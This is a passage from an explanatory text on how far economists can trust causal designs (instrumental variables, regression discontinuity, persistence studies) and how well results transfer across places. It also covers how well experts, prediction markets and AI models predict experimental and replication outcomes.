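Researchers can also look for an outside factor, called an instrument, that makes some people more likely to get the treatment. Suppose 50% of people who live near the training centre enrol, compared with 30% of those who live far away, and that those nearby earn $200 more on average. If the extra 20 percentage points of enrolment explain the whole difference in earnings, the effect of the course on each extra person who enrolled is

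*$200 ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = $1,000.*

The instrument must be unrelated to other causes of earnings, as it would be if people's homes were assigned at random. It must also affect earnings only through the course. If people near the centre also live closer to employers, and this adds $100 to their earnings, then the course accounts for only the other $100 of the difference, and its true effect is $500.

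The instrument must also be strong, meaning that it changes enrolment a good deal, because a weak instrument turns a small violation into a large error. If distance changed enrolment by only 2 percentage points, the same $100 error would add $100 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000 to the estimate.

Researchers can test an instrument's strength. They usually report an F-statistic, which measures how reliably the instrument predicts the treatment, and the conventional minimum is 10. They can't directly test whether distance affects earnings in other ways, but they can look at people who couldn't have taken the course, such as those too old to qualify. If older people who live near the centre also earn more, the instrument is probably invalid.

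In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), Lal, Lockhart and colleagues replicated 67 papers containing 70 instrumental variable designs. At least 11% of the designs had weak instruments. The share with statistically insignificant results rose from 10% as published to between 17% and 35% when Lal and colleagues used more reliable measures of uncertainty.

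Researchers usually use an instrument because they think an ordinary comparison exaggerates the effect, so the instrument's estimate should be smaller. In 68 of the 70 designs it was larger, and in 24 it was at least five times as large. The gap was widest for the weakest instruments, except where the instrument came from an experiment. We would expect this pattern if weak instruments were magnifying small violations of the assumptions, because the method divides by the instrument's effect on the supposed cause, which is small when the instrument is weak.

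Instrumental-variable estimates can also exceed ordinary ones for more innocent reasons. An ordinary comparison can understate an effect if researchers measure the treatment badly, and the people who respond to an instrument may benefit more than others. The winner's curse also contributes, since estimates from weak instruments are noisy. But these explanations don't easily account for the difference between experimental and other instruments, so Lal and colleagues are probably right that many of the estimates are biased. Instrumental-variable studies also show the clearest signs of p-hacking of any design in economics.

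### Regression discontinuity

Suppose the city admits everyone who scores at least 50 on an entrance test. People who scored 50 are probably very similar to people who scored 49, so any jump in earnings at the pass mark is probably due to the course. Researchers don't need to know what else affects earnings, as long as those other things don't also jump at 50.

They will jump if people can choose which side of the line to be on. Imagine 100 applicants just below the pass mark and 100 just above it, with 40 motivated people in each group. A sympathetic examiner gives an extra point to 20 of the motivated people who had just failed, so they pass. Now half of the 120 people above the line are motivated, compared with a quarter of the 80 below it. By the omitted-variable formula, a course with no effect would appear to raise earnings by $4,000 × (0.50 − 0.25) = $1,000.

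The sorting leaves 50% more people just above the line than just below it, so researchers test for a jump in the number of people at the cut-off. If the jump isn't statistically significant, they usually conclude that there was no sorting.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects that this conclusion doesn't follow, since a small study may fail to detect even a large jump. He instead tested whether the data could rule out a jump of 50%. In 44% of 45 tests, which used data from 36 publications, they could not. Failing to rule out a jump doesn't show that people sorted themselves, but he also estimated that the average jump was equivalent to 26%, which suggests that sorting is a problem in some of these studies.

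A valid regression discontinuity study can still be very imprecise, because only people near the line are informative. Fitzgerald's data came from *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021), which reanalysed studies in political science. Many of those studies compare candidates who narrowly won elections with candidates who narrowly lost. A study of recent elections for US state governors would have only about 200 observations, most of them not close. In the reanalysis, the estimates hardly changed but the standard errors grew, and most of the studies had little chance of detecting an effect unless it was large. Economists more often use large administrative datasets, so their estimates are probably more precise.

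### Distant history and the present

Causes are especially hard to isolate in studies of persistence, which link events in the distant past to differences between places today. In a well-known 2011 study, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors had suffered most from the slave trade were less trusting than others. Researchers can't test such a link by experiment, and many other things have happened in the same places since then that could also explain the difference.

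Neighbouring places also resemble each other. Suppose researchers compare 100 districts and get an estimate four standard errors from zero, normally very strong evidence. If the districts form four regions of 25 and are almost identical within each region, the study has closer to four observations than 100. The correct standard error would be about √25 = 5 times larger, which puts the estimate only 0.8 standard errors from zero.

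Two unrelated things can also both change gradually across a region. If a country's north happens to have had more monasteries in 1300 and to be richer today, almost any measure of medieval religion will appear to explain modern income.

Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested how much this matters by generating spatial noise: random maps in which nearby places have similar values. When Kelly used one map to predict another, the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude. For example, a p-value that should have been 0.1 might have come out as 0.0001. Kelly then replaced the historical variable with noise in 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, the noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable had.

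In *Understanding persistence* (2020), Kelly looked at 25 studies, 14 of which reported results more than 3.3 standard errors from zero. After Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends, the effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. Kelly (2021) tested 20 studies against noise with the same spatial structure as the data, and few did substantially better than the noise.

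Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the criticism further in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They propose allowing for broad geographical trends and treating large groups of neighbouring places, instead of single places, as the independent observations.

Defenders of persistence research can reply that removing geographical trends may remove real effects too. If the slave trade damaged trust across a whole region, that damage is a geographical trend, so an estimate that halves after the adjustment may have been right before it. They can also point to evidence that doesn't depend only on location. Nunn and Wantchekon, for example, separated the history of people's ancestors from the history of the place where they now live, and found that the ancestors' history mattered in its own right.

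These are reasonable replies. Kelly's results undermine the usual argument that an association must be real because it is so strong, though they don't prove that any particular historical claim is false. Kelly recommends treating persistence studies with some caution unless they report how similar neighbouring places are and how well noise would have performed. That seems right, and it applies to any study that relies mainly on comparing places on a map.

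### Whether economists have become better at finding causes

In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that economists tried many analyses and published the ones they liked, so hardly anyone took anyone else's results seriously. In his main example, each execution appeared to prevent as many as 29 murders or to cause 12, depending on which variables he included. He wanted economists to report the whole range of answers that reasonable analyses could give.

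Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 2010 that empirical economics had since gone through a "credibility revolution". They credited this mostly to better research designs, such as experiments and the three designs above, and much less to the kind of sensitivity analysis Leamer had recommended. They argued that the choice of analysis matters less when the design is good.

LaLonde's table supports them on this point. Across methods, the estimates ranged from $662 to $897 with the experimental control group, but from −$15,578 to $425 with the PSID. Economists also seem to respond to criticism of their methods. Hull found that switching from the old method to one of the newer ones changed the estimate's sign about 16 percentage points less often in papers published since 2021, after the problem with forbidden comparisons became well known. He notes that other improvements could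 explain the fall.

But a natural experiment leaves researchers with many more choices than a lottery does. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers that relied on just 13 natural experiments. The agents tried many analyses for each paper, and on average only 25% supported the paper's claim about the direction of an effect. In 42% of cases, the original authors had not discussed the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim. Claims based on regression discontinuity were more robust than those based on difference-in-differences, and claims based on instrumental variables were less robust.

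The 25% figure may be too pessimistic. The agents didn't always have the original data and code, and an expert might reject some of the analyses they tried. Even so, Leamer's complaint still applies to much of this research.

Other critics, including James Heckman and Angus Deaton, accept that the new designs can be credible but object that they answer narrower questions. In the example of the training centre, the instrument measured the effect only on the 20% of nearby residents who enrolled because the centre was close. Suppose they gain $1,000 each, while the 30% who would have travelled any distance gain $3,000. The average gain among everyone nearby who enrols is then

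*(0.20 × $1,000 + 0.30 × $3,000) ÷ 0.50 = $2,200.*

A perfect instrumental-variable study would find $1,000. That estimate is too low for a city deciding whether to close the course but may be about right for one deciding whether to open a second centre closer to people who don't currently enrol. Likewise, a regression discontinuity study measures the effect on people near the pass mark, who may gain more or less than those with much lower scores. To predict effects on other people, economists need further assumptions, often in the form of a structural model.

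Guido Imbens defended the narrower estimates in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010). LATE stands for "local average treatment effect", the effect on the people who respond to the instrument. He argued that a credible answer for some people is more useful than an unreliable answer for everyone. His argument is persuasive when the alternative is a comparison like LaLonde's simplest one, but less so when economists choose their questions to suit the available designs, because many important policies, such as a change in how a central bank sets interest rates, affect a whole country at once and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

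## Whether an effect holds in another place, time or scale

A training course may do nothing for earnings in one town even if repeated studies have found that it raises them in another. The results of one development programme have usually been a poor guide to those of similar programmes elsewhere, but some kinds of programme have had much more consistent results than others.

A study in a new place may get a different result because its design is different. *Sign congruence, external validity, and replication* argues that two studies provide evidence about whether an effect holds in a new setting only if they have essentially the same design. For example, if a training study in one town measures earnings after one year and a study in another town measures them after three, the difference in timing may explain the difference in results.

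### Why effects differ

Some effects change because the people are different. Suppose the course raises earnings by $3,500 for people who never finished school and by $500 for everyone else. In the original town, half the participants had not finished school, so the average gain was $2,000. In the city, only 10% of applicants have not finished school, so the average gain would be 0.1 × $3,500 + 0.9 × $500 = $800. If the researchers published separate results for the two groups, the city could do this calculation.

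Adjusting for individual characteristics may not be enough to predict an effect in a new setting. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, in *From Local to Global*, used censuses from around the world to study over 100 replications of a natural experiment. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and economists have used this to study how family size affects parents' work. When Dehejia and his colleagues predicted the effects in new settings, information about the country reduced their errors more than information about individual families.

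An effect also depends on what people would have done otherwise. The control group in the original study got no training. If the city's colleges already offer a free course that raises earnings by $1,500, a new course that raises them by $2,000 adds only $500 for people who would have taken the old one.

Other effects appear only when a programme is large. Imagine 200 people competing for 100 jobs. Without training, any 100 of them would get about 50 jobs. Researchers train 100 of them at random, and the trained people get 70 of the jobs and the others get 30. The measured effect is a 40 percentage point rise in employment, but the number of people in work hasn't changed. If the city trains all 200, there will still be only 100 jobs.

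In 2013 Bruno Crépon and colleagues published a French experiment that gave help finding work to a larger share of young jobseekers in some areas than in others. This let them measure whether the help harmed jobseekers who didn't get it. Those who got help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers in the same area, so the net benefit was very small.

### The same programme under different management

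After charities in western Kenya and India raised pupils' test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, the Kenyan government decided to hire 18,000 such teachers nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the programme would still work. They randomly assigned 192 government primary schools to get an extra teacher managed by the charity World Vision, an extra teacher managed by the education ministry, or no extra teacher.

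Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, and the gains appeared across very different parts of Kenya. The ministry's schools showed no detectable effect. Differences between the pupils can't easily explain the gap, because a lottery decided whether the charity or the ministry managed the teacher.

Bold and colleagues blame problems in carrying out the programme and the politics of expanding it. The national teachers' union fought the short contracts, and the government eventually agreed to give the teachers permanent jobs, so they had less reason to work hard to get their contracts renewed. The earlier trials probably couldn't have revealed this problem, because a national union has little reason to fight a charity over a few dozen teachers. But the experiment compared only one charity with one ministry, so it doesn't show that governments always do worse.

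### Different years

The same people in the same place may also respond differently next year. *External Validity in a Stochastic World* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2020) used data that followed the same populations over time and found that the returns to investing in farms in India and Ghana, small businesses in Sri Lanka and schooling in Indonesia all varied significantly between periods. Part of the variation came from rainfall and prices.

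Suppose $100 of fertiliser earns a farmer a profit of $50 in a wet year and loses $20 in a dry one, and half of all years are wet. The average profit is $15. A trial of 10,000 farmers in a single wet year would find a profit of $50 with a very small standard error. Another 10,000 farmers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to $15, because they would all have had the same weather. Rosenzweig and Udry propose widening a study's confidence interval to allow for such shocks, using estimates of how much they vary and how strongly they change the effect. A study of job training in a boom year has the same problem, but this adjustment is harder to estimate because economists have far less data on booms than on rain.

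### The likely range in a new place

Suppose researchers have now tested the course in many towns. On average it raised earnings by 10%, with a standard error (se) of 2%. The true effects also differed between towns, with a standard deviation of 10%. Statisticians call this spread τ (tau). The 95% range for the average effect uses only the standard error:

*0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.02 = 0.06 to 0.14*

The city needs a range for its own effect, which may be well above or below the average. This range, called a prediction interval, also includes τ:

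*mean ± 1.96 × √(τ² + se²) = 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.02²) = about −0.10 to 0.30*

The course has about an 84% chance of raising earnings in the city at all, but only about a 65% chance of raising them by at least the 6% ($1,200) needed to cover its cost. Testing more people in the same towns would hardly narrow the range, which would still run from about −0.10 to 0.30 even with a standard error of zero.

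The city should also use τ to decide how far to shrink a local result towards the average of other towns. Suppose a local trial of 900 people finds a gain of 2%, with a standard error of 4%. The city's best guess is about 3% if τ is 10%, but about 8% if τ is 1%.

Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, checked what happens when readers ignore τ. They grouped studies that measured similar effects. In each group, they set one study aside and used the others to calculate a range that should contain that study's estimate 80% of the time. The range allowed for sampling error in all the studies, including the one set aside.

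| Studies | New estimates inside the 80% range, ignoring τ | Allowing for τ |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments, predicted from two others | 64% | 80% |
| Psychology experiments, predicted from five others | 71% | 88% |
| Microcredit trials | 73% | 87% |
| Government nudges, grouped by type of nudge | 38% | 95% |
| Government nudges, grouped by title of trial | 42% | 91% |

The psychology experiments came from a project in which 36 sites tested the same effects, so even deliberate copies of a study can have different true effects. The microcredit figure covers only 15 predictions and could be below 80% by chance. When Schorfheide and You regrouped those trials at random, between 53% and 73% of the new estimates fell inside the range.

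The problem was worst for nudges. The spread of true effects (τ) was typically about 15 times the average standard error, partly because the groups combined nudges that had different methods or aims. The reported standard errors were therefore almost useless for predicting the next result. Allowing for τ made the ranges for nudges too wide, which is a safer mistake than making them too narrow.

### How well one study predicts the next

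In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) collected 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, including school meals, bed nets and microfinance. According to the summary of the published results in Collins's *Generalisability*, using one study to predict the direction of the effect in a similar study would give the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect would typically be wrong by about 249%. Vivalt's 2019 slides give slightly better figures, 67% and 215%.

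These are medians, and programmes differed a lot. In the 2019 version, the direction of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria, text-message reminders on attendance, and conditional cash transfers (payments like those of Mexico's Progresa programme) on school enrolment. For microfinance and lessons in managing money, predictions of most outcomes were only slightly better than a coin toss.

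The direction of an effect can be predictable even when its size varies. Across 36 studies of cash transfers and enrolment, Vivalt attributed about 96% of the variation in results to real differences rather than sampling error. But the average effect was large compared with those differences, so the true effects were nearly all positive. In the training example, halving τ to 5% would raise the chance of a benefit from 84% to 97%.

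Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, by about 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations in the 2019 version. In the training study, that difference would be roughly $700. This fits the Kenyan result, but nobody assigned these programmes to governments at random, and governments may take on harder problems.

Vivalt's accuracy figures apply to someone who knows only the type of programme and the outcome. Knowing more can improve the prediction. For example, the most useful study characteristic explained about two thirds of the real variation in deworming's effect on children's weight. That figure is probably too high, because there were only nine studies and she picked the characteristic that fitted best.

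Results can also look more different across places than they are. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) pooled seven randomised trials in which lenders offered small loans to more people. Average interest rates ranged from 12% a year in Ethiopia to 100% in Mexico, and five of the seven places already had competing lenders. The table shows the effects on household business profits, as Schorfheide and You report them, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

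| Country | Effect on profit per two weeks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | $66.56 | $78.13 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | $37.53 | $19.78 |
| Morocco | $17.54 | $11.40 |
| India | $16.72 | $11.83 |
| Ethiopia | $7.29 | $7.89 |
| Mongolia | −$0.34 | $0.22 |
| Mexico | −$4.55 | $5.88 |

A reader might conclude that microcredit works very well in the Philippines and fails in Mexico. But none of the seven estimates is significantly different from zero, and the one from the Philippines is so imprecise that it is hardly evidence of anything. Meager separated real differences from sampling error by calculating, for each trial,

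*share due to sampling error = se² ÷ (τ² + se²)*

If τ were $10, this share would be 98% for the Philippines and 26% for Mexico. Meager estimated that sampling error made up about 60% of the variation between the trials, averaged over several outcomes and measures. The estimated average effects were around 5% of the control group's level, and the true averages may have been zero.

Meager concluded that the microcredit trials were reasonably informative about each other, while Vivalt found that the direction of microfinance's effects was barely predictable. Both can be right, because if the true effects are all close to zero, small differences between places will make some positive and others negative. A government could still learn from these trials that microcredit is unlikely to transform its poor households' incomes.

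Meager found that the loans' effect on profit was precisely estimated and close to zero for households with no previous business. For households that already had a business, the effect was larger on average but varied more between places. Interest rates and other economic features of the loans predicted the differences between trials better than the trials' research methods did, although seven trials are too few to be confident about this.

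### Nudges in journals and in government

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges in academic journals with those of two large American "Nudge Units", teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. They obtained all 126 trials the units had run, covering 23 million people. The outcome was usually the share of people who did something, such as signing up for a programme. Nudges raised this share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

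It would be easy to blame the government, as in Kenya, or to conclude that nudges stop working on a large scale. But DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias in the academic journals, which the low statistical power of the academic trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves, such as their topic and how they tried to change behaviour. In percentage points, the breakdown is roughly:

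| | Effect on take-up |
|---|---|
| Average in academic journals | 8.7 |
| Selective publication, made worse by low power | −5.1 |
| Different kinds of nudge, and a small remainder | −2.2 |
| Average in the Nudge Units | 1.4 |

Suppose an agency sends a nudge to 100,000 people and, based on journal articles, expects 8,700 more of them to sign up, but only 1,400 do. On these figures, the agency should not have expected about 5,100 of the missing 7,300 sign-ups, because the average academic nudge wouldn't have produced them either. Only the remaining 2,200 or so are missing because the effect didn't fully carry over to the agency's setting.

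The 70% figure depends on a statistical model of which results journals publish, so the true share could be higher or lower. The government trials were also not copies of the academic ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when an agency uses a particular successful nudge on more people. DellaVigna and Linos suspect that institutional constraints matter in other large programmes too. For example, an agency that can only change the wording of a letter can't copy a nudge that relies on personal visits.

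Publication bias can't explain the difference in Kenya, because the same experiment measured the effect under both managers. Nor can it explain the poor predictions in Schorfheide and You's test, which used the Nudge Units' own unpublished trials. So even after correcting the average for publication bias, a forecaster still needs to allow for large differences between nudges.

### Economic models and machine learning in new settings

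Averages of past trials are not much help when a new policy or choice is unlike any in those trials. Economists can then use a model, either one derived from theory or a flexible machine-learning method that looks for any pattern in the data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of model using data from 44 groups of people who had said what guaranteed payment they considered as good as a lottery. The economic models included cumulative prospect theory, which predicts such answers well when researchers fit it to the same group of people.

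When the researchers estimated and tested each method on the same group, the machine-learning methods were more accurate in 38 of the 44 groups, but the average error of prospect theory was only about 6% larger. When they estimated each method on one group and tested it on another, the 95th-percentile error was about twice as large for machine learning as for the economic models. Machine learning was sometimes much worse than prospect theory and rarely much better.

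Andrews and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose a group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A basic machine-learning method trained only on this lottery will predict $3 for every lottery. Fitting an economic model to the same data gives an estimate of how much the group dislikes risk. For a new lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, the economic model will predict a value of nearly $11, while the machine-learning method will still predict $3, even though this lottery always pays at least $10.

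Theory's advantage disappeared when only the people changed. In one set of 30 groups from different countries, almost everyone valued the same 27 lotteries, and all the methods transferred about equally well. The advantage also shrank when the researchers used three groups instead of one to estimate each method. The first result suggests theory helps most when a policy changes the choices people face, as when Todd and Wolpin predicted the effect of a school subsidy that the families in their data had never received. It may help less when a city offers the same course to different people. Valuing lotteries is much simpler than either of these situations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

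Researchers can also combine economic models with machine learning. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on data simulated with an economic model and then on real data. It predicted the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price) substantially better than either the economic model or machine learning alone.

### Whether many trials can justify transfer

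Deaton and Cartwright think researchers need a further argument even to extend a trial's result to the rest of the same town, because the people in the trial may have volunteered or been easy to reach. They think trials contribute to useful predictions only as part of a longer research programme that also uses theory and other methods to discover why things work.

The usual reply is that this problem comes from relying on one trial, and that many trials can solve it. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit*, a plain-language summary of Meager's research, argues that studies from different contexts are worth more together than separately, because researchers can use them to estimate both an effect's average and how much it varies. In lecture slides, Udry (2024) presents combining studies as one of two ways to cope with effects that differ from place to place, along with building models.

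The reply is a good one, but the prediction interval is valid only if the new place is like another draw from the same collection of places, and the trials can't test that assumption. Meager acknowledges this and leaves it to policymakers to judge whether their setting is comparable. She also warns that her results may not apply to places where nobody could have run a randomised trial.

The assumption can fail even with a lot of data. In 2015 Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomised trials in which the company Opower sent American households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions of energy savings based on detailed data from the first ten sites were much too high for the next 101. The programme worked unusually well in the places that adopted it first.

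Deaton and Cartwright are therefore right that transferring a result always needs an argument from outside the trials, but having many trials makes that argument easier. Instead of assuming that it closely resembles the one town studied, a city with 30 studies has to assume only that it is not very unusual compared with the 30 towns. It can also see how wrong a prediction might be.

The course may have worked because the original towns were short of welders. Knowing why it worked would help the city judge where in the range its own gain is likely to fall.

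## Whether experts, markets and AI models can predict research results

If a city can't find a trial of its training course anywhere similar, it could ask informed people what the course would do. If they can usually predict such results, economics has usable knowledge even where nobody has run the right study. Readers could also discount unreliable findings early if these people can tell which published findings will fail in new data. So far, people have done better than chance at both tasks, but not well enough to replace the studies. AI models have recently become good at predicting experiments, but the evidence that they can identify unreliable papers is weaker.

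### Predicting an experiment before the result is known

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had about 10,000 online workers alternate between pressing two keys as often as they could for ten minutes. They randomly assigned each worker to one of 18 versions of the task, which had different payments or encouragement, such as a donation to charity. They then told 208 academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict the average number of presses in the other 15.

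The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments were all unrelated to accuracy. As a group, the experts predicted the number of presses better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the versions from least to most effective. The companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), reports that a sizeable share of the experts wrongly expected payment to crowd out people's own motivation.

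Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out:

*average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts*

Averaging people's predictions reduces their individual errors, but not the errors they all share. Suppose the training course really raises earnings by $1,000, and three people predict $400, $1,200 and $2,000. They miss by $600, $200 and $1,000, while their average, $1,200, misses by only $200. The second person did equally well, but nobody knew in advance whom to trust. If all three had guessed $1,000 higher, the average would have missed by $1,200.

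On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post studies and other people forecast the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts and included 66 with known results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference.

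More confident forecasters were less accurate, although confidence had modestly predicted accuracy in the key-pressing study. Track records were more useful than confidence, because people who forecast one study well tended to do well on others. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend giving those people's forecasts more weight and shrinking the average forecast.

Optimism can also lead researchers to recruit too few participants. If they expect the course to raise earnings by $2,000, they will calculate that about 1,100 participants give them 80% power. If the true gain is $1,000, that sample gives them only about 29% power.

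Telling forecasters about earlier evidence may not correct their forecasts. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes an experiment in which some forecasters learned that a pilot of the programme had found no effect. Their forecasts hardly changed, and self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to the pilot's result.

Policymakers often need to know only which of two policies will work better. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, collected 104 papers with forecasts of more than 3,000 outcomes, and found that some ways of combining forecasts chose the better policy more often than guessing would. One of their examples shows how badly a consensus can fail. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and recorded how many people contacted the owner:

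| Money in the wallet | Return rate economists predicted | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists expected a larger sum to make people slightly less honest, and it made them much more honest.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

In a prediction market on replication, people trade a contract that pays $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 70%, because anyone who thinks it is higher can expect to profit by buying.

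Traders have been too optimistic as well. Prices implied that 75% of the 18 economics experiments Camerer and his colleagues repeated would replicate, but 61% did. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports a similar gap of about 10 percentage points across several early projects. Still, in the data that Evans and colleagues collected, market prices had a correlation of 0.54 with whether studies replicated, compared with 0.47 for the average survey answer. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues found effects of about the usual size in psychology, and concluded that running a replication is much more informative than betting on one.

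The traders' skill may not depend much on expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, and they were right 59% of the time. When researchers also told them how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67% of the time. Replication may be predictable mostly from the strength of the original evidence, since Vu and Faridani's rule, which uses little more than the p-value, did slightly better than prediction markets.

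The largest test of human predictions comes from SCORE, the American research programme that also produced the 2026 projects by Miske, Aczel, Tyner and their colleagues. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two methods that were both used to rate 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets with real rewards. The repliCATS project had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically.

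The organisers could check the predictions against only 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73% correctly and repliCATS 68%, each figure being the median across several scoring methods. About half of the papers in SCORE's main replication project replicated, so a coin toss is a reasonable benchmark. With 37 studies, however, the 95% range for the 73% figure is about 59% to 87%, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but it uses the metric on which each method scored highest.

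The two methods ranked findings equally well. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method had about a 76% chance of scoring the replicated one higher. This probability is called the AUC, and random guessing would give 50%.

### Automated predictions of replication

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems, one of which ran prediction markets populated by bots. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the systems could distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to imitate human experts' ratings, which probably made the task harder, because a system that copies imperfect ratings adds its own errors to the experts'. The result was still disappointing, because *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd,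 Dreber and colleagues, 2019) had reported about 70% accuracy for a statistical model trained directly on replication outcomes.

The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE, then ran a public contest open to any automated method, including language models. It graded each team by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the team's stated probabilities and the outcomes. A team that gives a finding an 80% chance of replicating scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. The benchmark is again 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

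| Round | Findings scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | How much more often the top-rated fifth replicated than the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The teams improved a great deal after the first round, but these figures overstate how well they did, because each team could submit several sets of predictions and only its best set counts here. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the median accuracy rose only from 51% to 63% between the first two rounds, and the median AUC from 53% to 66%. People did better in SCORE, though they were predicting different findings.

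The third round used studies of health behaviour, and 46% replicated, down from 55% in the second. Center for Open Science staff suggest that teams had become used to the higher rate, which would explain why their most confident predictions were wrong too often. A reader who applied the same tool to a new branch of economics could have the same problem.

The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. The prediction markets in Vu and Faridani's comparison didn't meet this standard either.

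### AI models as forecasters of experiments

Language models have done better at predicting experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate the responses of thousands of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

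A model's predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If a model predicted exactly twice the true effect every time, the correlation would be 1. Most of these experiments also tested how a text changes people's survey answers, which is very different from testing how a course changes their earnings.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) is a much closer test. Before running a trial, economists often register a public description of what they plan to do and measure. Vivalt gave six AI models such descriptions and asked them to predict the numerical results, which researchers first released in 2026. The table shows the errors for the most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

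| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | – | 0.040 |

The model's skill score, the measure used earlier for inflation forecasts, is about 0.39 relative to the average of the other papers. This understates its accuracy because the published results include chance variation that nobody could have predicted. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that variation, the model's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for the average of the other papers, which gives a skill score of 0.55.

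For the training course, where earnings have a standard deviation of $12,000, the median error would be about $640 and the average error about $1,180. These errors are large for a city that needs to know whether the gain exceeds $1,200. But small trials are inaccurate too. In standard deviations, a trial that splits *N* people into two equal groups has an expected squared error of 4/*N*, which matches the AI forecast's 0.0145 when *N* is about 276. So if the course is typical of the studies in the sample, the AI forecast is roughly as accurate as a local trial of 276 people. Even just predicting the average of the other papers is as accurate as a trial of about 124, mostly because the effects in these papers tend to be small.

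The models also estimated their own uncertainty well, unlike the human forecasters on the prediction platform. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, and results were harder to predict where the ranges were wider. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was overconfident, with only 65% of results inside its ranges.

Vivalt did not ask human experts the same questions, so the study can't show that AI models beat them. The sample is also narrow. Vivalt extracted 14,103 questions from the descriptions, but only about a tenth had a published result that matched well enough to use. Detailed descriptions seem to be easier to forecast from. Of the 39 papers that supplied the questions, 37 described randomised trials. The other two studied bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Forecasting the effects of national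 policies such as tariffs is therefore a different and probably harder problem.

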